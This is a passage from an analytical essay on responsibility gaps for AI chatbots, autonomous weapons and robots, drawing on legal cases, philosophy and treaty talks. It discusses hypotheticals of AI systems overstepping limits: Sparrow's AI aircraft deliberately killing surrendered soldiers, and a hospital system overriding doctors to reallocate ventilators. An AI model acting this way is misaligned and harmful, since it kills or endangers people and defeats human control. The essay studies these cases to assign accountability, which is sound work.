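Both courts applied a fault standard, so the different results come mainly from the facts. Air Canada used its chatbot to answer customers' questions about its own fares. It knew the correct answer and could have tested the chatbot on it in a few minutes. The Chinese provider could not check every fact about every university. Moffatt also bought a ticket because of what he read. If the university had run the chatbot on its admissions page and Liang had paid a deposit because of a false answer, his case would have been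 much more like Moffatt's.

The Hangzhou court's reasoning about promises is harder to apply to agents authorized to make deals. If a retailer's agent offers a customer a refund, the retailer has chosen to negotiate through that agent, and the offer would usually count as the retailer's own under attribution rules. The offer in the Hangzhou case, 100,000 yuan for a mistake about a campus, is different because few reasonable people would think the provider meant it.

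### The Accountability Horizon

Courts in these cases looked for one responsible business. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, present a mathematical proof that this can become impossible when people and highly autonomous agents work together. They assume that an acceptable way of assigning responsibility must satisfy four axioms:

1. Attributability: a participant is responsible only if it helped to cause the outcome.
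2. Foreseeability bound: its responsibility cannot exceed its ability to predict the outcome.
3. Non-vacuity: for every type of outcome, at least one participant has more than a trivial share.
4. Completeness: the shares add up to the whole, with nothing left over.

The theorem applies to groups in which humans and agents influence each other in a cycle, as when a doctor responds to an agent's advice and the agent then responds to the doctor. It also assumes that each agent's behaviour mixes human-directed and self-directed parts. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure "compound autonomy" by multiplying how often an agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve by how far it forms its beliefs independently. If even the least autonomous agent exceeds the threshold

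Λ* = 1 − 1/n

then no method of assigning individual shares can satisfy all four axioms. Here n is the size of the smallest cycle that includes both humans and agents. Below the threshold, they show how to construct a method that works.

A simplified calculation gives the same threshold. Suppose each of n participants can foresee at most a fraction 1 − Λ of the outcome, where Λ is the compound autonomy. Their shares of responsibility then add up to at most n(1 − Λ), which is less than 1 when Λ exceeds 1 − 1/n. With three participants, the threshold is about 0.67. If compound autonomy is 0.8, each can bear at most 20% of the responsibility, which leaves at least 40% unassigned and violates completeness.

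The conclusion therefore depends heavily on two of the axioms. Without completeness, the remaining 40% is harm that nobody could have foreseen, and the victim can be left to bear the loss, as happens under negligence law after a residual accident. Tibebu and Shemtaga defend completeness partly with the legal principle that every actionable harm has a defendant, but a harm is actionable only if the law gives someone a claim, and negligence law gives the victim of a residual accident no claim.

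If responsibility isn't limited to what a party could have foreseen, one party can bear all of it. Strict liability is designed to do this. In Germany, the keeper of a driverless car pays for injuries that nobody could have predicted. Blaming the keeper for those injuries would be objectionable, but making the keeper pay the hospital bills is much less so, particularly because the keeper must carry insurance.

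Tibebu and Shemtaga confine the theorem to "single-locus" accountability. They mention a precedent for alternatives, joint and several liability, which lets a victim claim the full sum from any of several defendants. Their tests on 3,000 simulated groups confirm that the mathematics behaves as predicted within the model, but don't show that real institutions must accept the axioms. The claim that more oversight cannot solve the problem holds only at a fixed level of autonomy. Requiring approval for more of an agent's actions can lower its autonomy, possibly below the threshold.

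Their own example may have an ordinary legal answer. A hospital system overrides the doctors' protocol and reallocates ventilators, and a patient dies. They conclude that existing frameworks give no satisfactory answer, because the doctor did not make the decision and the developer could not foresee the death. But a court would also consider the hospital, which decided to let software move ventilators without a doctor's approval. The hospital might not have predicted this patient's death, but negligence law requires only that it could have foreseen harm of that general kind, and hospitals know that patients can die without ventilators.

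## Autonomous weapons and the argument that nobody is to blame

An insurer can pay for a death that nobody could have predicted, but a person deserves blame only for what they could control and could have known about. Some philosophers argue that machines acting with no human in the loop will cause deaths for which nobody meets both conditions. They write mostly about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. If such a weapon killed soldiers who had surrendered, many people would want somebody to stand trial, even if the families were compensated.

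### Matthias on machines that learn

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), begins with machines that do not learn. The manual describes what the machine will do, and an operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the results. If a candle burns down its owner's house, the owner is responsible, but if it explodes, the maker is responsible, because nobody using a candle expects an explosion.

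Matthias thinks this division fails for machines that learn. The argument runs as follows:

1. People deserve blame for what a machine does only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently.
2. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict or control what it does in a particular situation.
3. Nobody else has enough control over the machine either.
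4. It is therefore unfair to blame anyone for what it does.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that the machine itself cannot deserve blame. Köhler (2020) makes this assumption explicit in *Instrumental Robots*, stating that only moral agents can be morally responsible and that current AI systems are not moral agents.

Matthias spends most of the paper defending the second premise. A programmer can read ordinary code line by line and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned as a mass of numbers that nobody can read that way, so its developers have to infer its behaviour from tests. If it keeps learning after delivery, its behaviour can change after the last test. It also learns by trial and error, so some mistakes are unavoidable.

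In one example, a lift system adapts to the traffic in a tall office building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses an important meeting and suffers a great loss. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually become as short as possible, but it could not have predicted this wait.

However, the manufacturer could have added a rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes, whatever the system has learned. People can limit what a machine may do without controlling each action. Matthias replies to a related point in a footnote, arguing that even if 97% of lifts work almost perfectly, there is no guarantee that the next one will. This is a good objection to relying on averages, but it does not apply to a fixed limit that the machine cannot change.

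Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility together, and concludes that manufacturers and operators cannot be liable either. That does not follow for strict liability, which Germany, for example, imposes on the keepers of driverless cars. The argument is more persuasive when limited to blame.

### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by AI that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI has made no targeting error, and its orders were clear. It has a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, but that reason doesn't justify killing them. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when an AI does it.

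The programmer is to blame if the design was negligent. But if the manufacturer warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle accepts that risk. If the weapon learns from experience, its programmer may also be unable to predict or control its choices. Sparrow compares blaming the programmer to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

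**The commander.** Armies already hold officers responsible when artillery shells land off target. Sparrow objects that applying the same rule to autonomous weapons treats a weapon that chooses its own targets as if it were merely inaccurate. The commander's orders influence the weapon's choice but do not determine it, and the more autonomous the weapon is, the less fair it is to blame the commander.

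Sparrow argues that people can blame a machine only if they can punish it, and that punishment requires a capacity to suffer. The machine's suffering would have to matter so much that people would owe it compensation if they punished it and it turned out to be innocent. No existing weapon is close to being able to suffer in this way. If one ever could, sending it to war in place of a soldier would defeat the purpose of replacing soldiers, because its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death.

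Sparrow then adds the moral premise that an army may use a weapon only if someone can be responsible for the deaths it causes. In his view, this is the least respect an army owes its enemies and their families. He accepts that blameless accidents happen in every war and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. He argues that using them is unfair either to the victims or to an officer who takes the blame for something outside the officer's control.

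Requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem, but Sparrow doubts that armies would keep this rule. Combat is becoming too fast for human decisions, and an enemy can jam the link between a weapon and its operator. Once one country has weapons that work without the link, others will want them too.

In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, Michael Robillard argues that Sparrow's picture of the weapon is incoherent, because either the weapon really makes decisions and is responsible for them, or it does not and the decisions belong to the people behind it. Sparrow's best answer is a comparison with child soldiers. A ten-year-old with a rifle decides whom to shoot but cannot bear full moral responsibility for it, and the adult who gave the order does not control the shot.

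The comparison shows that something can make decisions without deserving blame for them, but someone else may still deserve it. In 2012, the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of recruiting children under 15 and using them in fighting. The prosecution did not have to prove that he controlled what each child did with a weapon.

### Blaming the decision to deploy

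Similarly, a commander can be to blame for releasing a weapon that cannot recognise a surrender. The weapon later selects its own targets, but the commander controlled the decision to release it.

Sparrow could reply that blame for taking a risk is different from blame for a killing. Suppose two commanders release identical weapons in identical conditions, and only one of the weapons kills prisoners. It seems odd to blame only one commander for the deaths when both made the same decision, but people already treat drunk drivers this way. A drunk driver who kills a pedestrian usually gets a much heavier sentence than one who gets home safely, although both took the same risk. Both drivers are to blame for taking that risk, whether or not luck should affect how much blame they deserve.

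This reply works only if releasing the weapon was unreasonable. Huzeyfe Demirtas compares a careful deployment to a soldier shooting an arrow into a war zone after taking all reasonable precautions. Demirtas thinks the soldier is not responsible for any death the arrow causes. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), objects that Demirtas has a malfunctioning AI in mind, whereas an autonomous weapon can kill the wrong person while functioning as intended. That difference matters less than Champagne suggests, because Cruise was responsible for its robotaxi's pullover rule even though the car responded as designed.

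Köhler sees no difference in principle between an AI system that acts under human supervision and an animal that a person uses as an instrument. A person who sets a dog on someone is responsible for the bite even though the dog acts by itself. The comparison is weaker for a weapon that has lost contact with its operator, because nobody can call it back.

*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) expresses the idea of earlier responsibility in formal logic. In one example, 15 kg of a pollutant is enough to kill the fish in a river, and two factories hold 20 kg each. Factory A dumps its pollutant, and factory B then decides whether to dump its own. Jiang and Naumov count a factory as responsible if it could have guaranteed that the fish survived. Factory A could not, because B might have dumped its pollutant even if A had not. Factory B could not either, because A had already dumped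 enough to kill the fish.

But if Factory A had dumped nothing, Factory B could have saved the fish and would have been responsible if they died. A is therefore responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible, which Jiang and Naumov call second-order responsibility. They prove that if n parties each decide once, in sequence, at least one of them is responsible at some order up to n.

A commander resembles factory A if they could have kept a human in the loop but chose an arrangement in which nobody would be to blame. But the proof covers every decision-maker, including machines. A weapon that decides last and could have held its fire therefore counts as responsible, which doesn't help if a weapon can't deserve blame. The definition also ignores what each party knew, so it covers only the part of Matthias's first premise about control.

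### Armies and other organisations

Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that Sparrow should look at the whole chain of command. One official may have accepted poor test results, another may have approved the weapon for use near towns, and a commander may have set too large a search area. None of them controlled the attack alone, but each may deserve part of the blame. This is the problem of many hands, which also arose in the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster.

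The organisation itself may also deserve blame. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that organisations can be responsible as groups if they can form judgments and act on them. An army might have no system for collecting reports of mistaken attacks, because setting one up was never anyone's job. It would be hard to blame any individual officer for that, but reasonable to blame the army.

Sparrow's argument about punishment also applies to an army, which can't suffer any more than a weapon can. If it pays a fine, taxpayers bear the cost. But an army can understand criticism through its members, apologise and change its procedures, which may be enough for some kinds of blame. Jiang and Naumov object, more practically, that group responsibility can lead to a "circle of blame" in which members blame each other. It is therefore best to assign individual duties before an attack, and to blame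 the organisation if it failed to do so.

Matthias has since emphasised powerful organisations too, telling The Irish Times in 2023 that closing the gap would require tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

### Accepting blame voluntarily

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens propose that a person could agree in advance to accept blame for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Maximilian Kiener argues that someone can also take responsibility afterwards. Either way, the victims' families would have someone to hold responsible. An officer who has to accept blame in advance also has a good reason to demand better tests.

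However, agreeing to accept blame does not make a person guilty. No court should let an innocent volunteer serve a murderer's sentence. An army could also pressure a junior officer into signing such an agreement, which would create a moral crumple zone by contract. The proposals are more convincing for answerability and compensation. A general can promise to explain every wrong attack, apologise to the families and resign if there are too many, much as the maker of the autonomous eye test promised to accept liability for its errors.

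### Is the gap harmful?

Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may exist but doubts that they do much harm. These gaps arise only when nobody was careless or malicious, so careless manufacturers and commanders still deserve blame and have a reason to be careful.

Champagne replies that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, just as a calamity is bad by definition. This is a weak argument, because choosing a word with a negative meaning does not show that anyone is worse off. One of Matthias's examples counts against it. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is responsible and society bears the cost, but this hardly seems a moral problem.

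Champagne's better argument is that true autonomy breaks the link between what a manufacturer did and what its machine later does, so people have no basis for calling the manufacturer careless. But this does not follow from autonomy alone, because releasing a badly tested weapon is careless even if nobody can explain the attack it later makes. Champagne also accepts that people can be made to answer for releasing such machines.

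John Danaher has argued that some responsibility gaps may be welcome. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients will leave someone to die whatever she does, and may feel guilty for years. Letting a machine decide might spare her that guilt. The argument has some appeal in a hospital when both choices are equally defensible, but much less in war, because the moral burden of killing gives soldiers and politicians a reason to avoid killing.

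### The retribution gap

In a 2016 paper, Danaher described a different problem, which he called the retribution gap. When an agent causes serious harm, people want to punish someone who deserves it. As robots do more, they will cause more of this harm, but a robot is not a fit subject for punishment, and its manufacturer or user may not deserve any. The gap is between people's desire to punish and the lack of anyone who deserves punishment.

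The public may find a scapegoat, most likely whoever was nearest to the machine. People may also lose trust in the law if courts repeatedly fail to convict anyone. Königs's reply does not remove these dangers, because people may want punishment even when nobody was careless. Danaher also sees a possible benefit, since the gap might encourage societies to rely less on retribution. That seems more likely after traffic accidents than after the killing of prisoners.

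### Four gaps and meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue that there are four responsibility gaps, and that Matthias described only one, the culpability gap. The table applies all four to an autonomous weapon that has killed civilians.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Every person involved took reasonable care |
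| Moral accountability | Someone who understands their own part and can explain it to those affected | The commander can't tell a family why the weapon attacked their car |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain the decision to citizens | A minister can't tell parliament how the army approved the weapon |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duties beforehand and are able and motivated to fulfil them | The engineers assume that preventing wrong attacks is the army's job |

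These gaps need different remedies. Better records would help with public accountability, but only if somebody outside the army can see them. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, considered a rule that governments must notify a legislative oversight body within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon. They compared six such bodies, including those in the United States, Britain and India, and found that at most one could lawfully receive the notification. The laws that give these bodies access to secret material often exclude particular operations still under way. This gap comes from secrecy laws, so it would exist even if the weapon were perfectly predictable.

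Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose to address all four gaps by designing systems for meaningful human control, which has two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people in charge. For example, if those people want to spare soldiers who surrender, the weapon must stop attacking anyone who does. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for it.

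Neither condition requires a person to approve every attack. A weapon with no human in the loop could therefore be under meaningful human control, while one whose operator approves every target without looking would not be. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report on drone swarms, similarly concludes that a human in the loop is not enough, and that people must be able to understand, contest and answer for what the system does.

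Sparrow's aircraft fails the tracking condition because it did not respond to clear evidence that the soldiers had surrendered. But an army would struggle to show that a weapon meets this condition, because no test can cover every combination of circumstances. Soldiers can surrender by raising their hands, waving a shirt or walking away from their guns, perhaps in smoke or at night.

### A commander who loses contact

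Suppose a commander releases a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. She sets the search area, a two-hour limit and one target type, missile launchers. After 20 minutes, jamming cuts her link to the drone. An hour later, the drone mistakes a water tanker for a launcher and kills the driver.

Nobody chose to attack the tanker. But suppose tests had shown that the drone mistakes one civilian lorry in 500 for a launcher, and the commander expected it to encounter 100 lorries. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong attack was

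1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

In a smaller area with only 25 lorries, the chance would have been about 5%. The commander could not have predicted which driver would die, but she could have reduced the risk by nearly three-quarters by choosing the smaller area. She is to blame if she had no good reason to search the larger one, though she may have had a very good reason if a launcher was about to fire on a city.

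The lost link does not excuse the commander, because jamming is common in war. Somebody decided beforehand whether the drone should continue, return or destroy itself if it lost contact. Even if the manufacturer set that behaviour, she should have known about it before releasing the drone.

She did lose the ability to respond to new information. The laws of war require an attacker to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. If refugees enter the search area after the link fails, she can't call off the attack, even if a colleague tells her at once. The longer the drone operates, the more the situation may have changed since she released it. A short time limit is therefore a way of keeping control, like running a mall's cleaning robot only after closing time.

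### War crimes and state responsibility

Even if the commander deserves blame, a criminal court may have to acquit her. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to attack civilians intentionally, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The commander intended to destroy launchers, and with an 18% chance of killing a driver, she probably did not know that the attack would cause excessive harm. Some international judges have accepted recklessness as grounds for conviction for certain crimes, but carelessness is not usually enough.

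Prosecutors could try command responsibility instead. Article 28 of the Statute makes military commanders liable if they knew or should have known that their forces were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures. This covers a form of negligence, but it assumes that a subordinate committed a crime. A drone cannot commit one, because it cannot form criminal intent. Vicarious liability raises the same difficulty when a company has replaced a cleaner with a robot.

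Malik and colleagues point to another obstacle, an appeal judgment at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander. The judges rejected negligence as a basis for command responsibility under that tribunal's rules. They required that the commander had information putting him on notice of crimes, and held that "the knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice". The Rome Statute's test is broader, so the ruling does not settle how the International Criminal Court would decide. But if a weapon acts within seconds, its commander may have no warning before the first wrong attack. A commander who keeps using the weapon after several wrong attacks can no longer claim to have had no warning.

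State responsibility does not generally depend on anyone's intent. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do because they are part of the state. Malik and colleagues explain that this is so whether a soldier or a machine carried out the attack. The injured state must still show that the attack broke a rule of international law, such as the duty to take feasible precautions to protect civilians. An army can break that duty through carelessness that would not make any officer a war criminal.

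| What the commander did | Is she to blame? | Has she committed a war crime? | Has the state broken the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released the drone over a busy road, knowing it would kill many civilians for little military gain | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Never read the test results and chose a needlessly large area | Yes | Probably not | Probably |
| Learned while the link still worked that the drone was about to attack a bus, and let it continue | Yes | Probably | Yes |
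| Read thorough tests and chose a nearly empty area, but the drone still hit a tanker | No | No | Probably not |

Criminal law leaves a gap in the case of the careless commander who never read the test results, and state responsibility can fill it. But if the commander was careful and the attack broke no rule, the state owes the driver's family nothing. Rebecca Crootof has proposed a law of "war torts" that would make states responsible for harm from autonomous weapons without requiring an individual's criminal intent. Even when a state has broken the law, the family usually can't sue it in another country's courts, and may have to rely on its own government to seek compensation.

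### What governments have agreed

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban these weapons or require a human in the loop. Senior officials must review many of them before development and again before use. A weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must stop attacking or get an operator's input before continuing.

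The directive also requires people who authorise or operate these weapons to use appropriate care and follow the laws of war. It relies on human judgment mainly when people design the weapons, set their parameters and deploy them, and does not require anyone to approve each target. Focusing on these stages would help to identify which decisions to examine after a wrong attack. But the directive is an internal policy that the department can change, and it leaves "appropriate" to be judged case by case.

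States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes a proposal by Austria, Brazil and five other states to negotiate binding rules during 2027. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a resolution that Løvold treats as evidence of broad support for international controls (*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026).

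But the convention works by consensus, so one state can block a decision. At its review conference in Geneva that November, the United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that existing law already covered these weapons. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that at about 2 a.m. on the last night, delegates were considering a plan to "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

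The conference's final text gives a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The conference's Swiss president called this a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported such rules or were open to negotiating them.

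A treaty could make blame easier to assign by specifying what a careful commander has to do. Since 2021, the Red Cross has called for limits on autonomous weapons' targets, duration and area of use. If states adopted such limits and made it a crime to exceed them, a prosecutor could compare the commander's settings with those limits and would no longer have to prove that she knew civilians would die.

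The United States and China also discussed human control that month, when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. Even in writing, "involved" could mean approving every target or approving the weapon only once, years before it kills anyone.

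### Do the premises hold for a cleaning robot?

Matthias also applies the argument to an imaginary robot pet that learns to gallop because this makes its battery last longer, then runs into a small child. He asks whether the manufacturer is responsible, or the parents who switched it on, or nobody.

The premise about learning mostly fails for the station's floor scrubber, which follows planned routes at a speed somebody chose and does not change its own braking rules. The deployer could not have known that a particular child would step out from behind a pillar, but could have known that people do, and could have asked how far the robot travels before it stops. Even the galloping pet is a doubtful example of a responsibility gap, because its manufacturer could have limited its speed while still letting it learn new ways of walking.

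The premise that blame requires control and knowledge and the assumption that the machine can't deserve blame both hold for the scrubber as much as for a weapon. Sparrow's further premise, that someone must be responsible for the deaths a weapon causes, is about deliberate killing in war and does not easily apply to a scrubber that was never meant to touch anyone. If the scrubber hurts a child in a residual accident, nobody deserves blame, and it is not obvious that anybody should.
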